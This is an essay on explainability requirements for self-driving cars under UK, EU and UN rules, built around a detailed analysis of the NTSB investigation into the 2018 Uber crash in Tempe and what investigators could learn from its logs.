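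The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets a standard of behaviour. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. These inspectors need to know what caused an incident, whereas an approval body may need only evidence that incidents are rare.

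### Rights and duties to explain

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duties to explain, but they barely apply to cars. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its abilities and limits. Knowing that a planner ignores cyclists would help meet Article 14, even if nobody could explain why the car made any particular stop.

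The Act leaves motor vehicles to their own safety legislation. The EU must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules for automated vehicles, but Articles 13 and 14 do not bind car manufacturers directly. The EU's 2026 decision to postpone the high-risk duties therefore has little immediate effect on driving networks.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them. The right applies only to listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and only when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It does not cover a passenger whose self-driving taxi brakes hard, or a driver who then hits the taxi from behind.

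Aviation guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations for people who use a system in operation, such as pilots, from explanations for developers and investigators. A pilot's explanation has to arrive in time and contain no more detail than she can use, while an investigator's can be far more detailed. The guidance doesn't apply to cars, but the same division would work for safety drivers and engineers.

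A manufacturer who relies on an explanation would also have to convince an authority that it is correct. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists explainability among seven main challenges for certification, separately from robustness and verifiability. The working group that wrote it included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways. The paper covers only systems that learn from labelled examples before going into service, so a planner trained by reinforcement learning is outside its scope.

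Researchers have since developed more ways to refute an explanation, but these have not become an agreed standard of proof for cars. The UN is still working out what to expect of AI in vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a draft that lists insufficient documentation and traceability as a risk and gives examples of good practice. GlobalAutoRegs lists the formal version as due in June 2027.

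The Netherlands has proposed to the same working group that vehicle AI be regulated through companies' processes instead of technical requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would avoid product-specific AI tests and new approval for each model update. It would also leave the manufacturer to judge whether an update has changed what the network responds to.

### A record that someone can read

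Authorities need records as well as arguments. Under the UN rules, vehicles must store safety-relevant data about automated driving. Sidley reports that the draft requires standard formats, protection against tampering, and "manufacturer-provided interpretive information". This last requirement is the closest the draft comes to requiring an explanation of an event, since investigators may not be able to understand a log without such information.

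Someone also has to choose what the car records. In *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, the British transport consultancy TRL describes asking its collision investigators to rank the data a recorder might keep. This is a sensible way to write a requirement for explanation because it starts from the people who will use the explanation.

### The crash in Tempe

A 2018 crash investigation shows how much investigators can learn from a good log. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with a safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

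The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The table gives the main changes in how the system classified her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
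| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking across the road the whole time. The system could not predict this because it ignored an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, and her earlier positions would have revealed her sideways movement. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains that the system predicted a path from an object's past positions and its "goal", which depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated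 it as standing still.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency but did not respond for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay the system could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but the system didn't warn the driver about the hazard.

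After the delay, if braking as hard as its limits allowed could still prevent the collision, the system would do so. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

### What explained it

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, rather than any of the above. She had looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and had looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lack of oversight.

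This choice depends on what we compare the crash with. The investigation contains evidence for at least three ways the crash might have gone differently.

| Change | Evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive safety driver | NTSB's analysis | Enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity |
| Volvo's own emergency braking switched on | Volvo's simulation of 20 versions of the woman's movement | No collision in 17, and impact below 10 mph in the other 3 |
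| Uber's software from September 2018 | Uber's replay of the recorded sensor data | Braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact |

All three can be true at once. The first matters for supervising test drivers, the second for backup systems, and the third for the engineer who must repair the software. The last two results come from companies with an interest in the outcome, and Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors.

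The log also allows a rough calculation of when the software lost its chance to prevent the crash. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second. To stop in that distance it needed a steady deceleration of

v² / 2d = 20² / (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 m/s²,

well below the system's limit of 7 m/s². The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, by 5 m/s² each second. Within both limits, a complete stop took about 42 metres, so the last chance to begin one came about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment the system was treating her as a bicycle riding along the next lane.

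The car was only about 22 metres from her when it detected the emergency. If it had started braking immediately within the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The one-second delay by itself therefore added little to the impact speed, and the slow build-up of braking added more. Uber later raised the limit on that build-up to 20 m/s² per second, which would have made the impact speed about 23 mph. These estimates leave out the slight braking already under way for a turn. They also leave out the possibility that she would have walked clear of a slower car, which is how most of the collisions were avoided in Volvo's simulation.

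The software didn't prevent the crash because its path predictions were wrong, and its rules for emergencies kept it from doing much to make the crash less severe. The NTSB criticised the decision not to brake fully when a crash was unavoidable. The UN draft would rule out that design because it requires the system to aim to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid.

### What an explanation method could have added

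An explanation method would have added very little for the path prediction and the braking, because people had written the relevant rules and the log recorded when each one applied. A heat map over the camera image could have highlighted the woman perfectly without showing anything about the positions the system had discarded.

The log does not show why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, since Uber's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. But according to the same report, the system could predict the path of someone crossing away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. So the design may explain the missing path prediction better than the misclassification. The classifier could have been responding to the bicycle, the darkness, her position on the map or a combination of these.

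Engineers could have distinguished between the possibilities with counterfactual tests, by replaying the scene without the bicycle, then with the bicycle but in daylight, then with a crosswalk added to the map. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes no such tests.

Uber's replay with newer software was an intervention, but it changed too many things at once to identify a cause. The new version kept an object's past positions after reclassification, no longer delayed its response and included other changes. It also classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact. The replay is good evidence that the new version would have braked for her. To find out whether keeping the past positions would have been enough, Uber would have had to make that change alone.

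The repair keeps an object's past positions however the system classifies it, which reduces the harm from a wrong classification. An investigator can accept that repair without knowing why the classifier made its mistake, but an engineer who wants to prevent similar mistakes elsewhere needs to know.

Experience on the route had not exposed the fault either. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, and the safety driver had completed it 73 times with the system in control. A staged crossing away from a crosswalk might have revealed the problem in an afternoon. Engineers already had a reason to try one, because the design made no provision for people who cross outside crosswalks.

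### When there are fewer steps to record

Uber's log was informative because the system had separate steps with readable outputs. An investigator could see "bicycle", then "left lane", then "action suppression". An end-to-end network might go from camera images to a trajectory without producing any of these labels. If a car driven by such a network had hit the woman in Tempe, its log might contain the images, a planned path straight ahead at 44 mph and a sudden change of plan 1.2 seconds before impact.

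From that record, investigators could establish when the car reacted, but not whether the network had failed to detect her, misclassified her as something stationary or predicted that she would stop. To find out, they would need to rerun the network on altered versions of the scene, which requires the original sensor data, the exact version of the network and a system that can reproduce its decisions. A recorder that kept only speed, braking and system status would meet many of an investigator's needs but make this test impossible.

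Recent investigations have not relied on such tests. NHTSA's inquiries into Zoox and Tesla concerned braking patterns across fleets, so the agency could decide much of what it had to, such as whether to order a recall, by counting incidents and examining the effect of a remedy. Incident counts would do little to explain why a particular car failed to brake for a particular person.

Investigators would also depend more on the manufacturer. In the Tempe crash, they could check the car's speed and movements against separate Volvo recorders, and the two sets of data agreed. But the system's object classifications came only from Uber, which prepared the playback at the NTSB's request. With a learned planner, the manufacturer may be the only organisation able to run the network, so an investigator who wants independent evidence needs either access to the network or the right to choose the tests.

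A driving model that writes reasons would log an apparently simple answer, such as "continuing because the road is clear". Investigators should check that answer, as they checked the safety driver's statement. She said she had been interacting with the car's tablet shortly before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes of the trip. Investigators could check the model's sentence by rewriting it and running the same scene again to see whether the driving changes.
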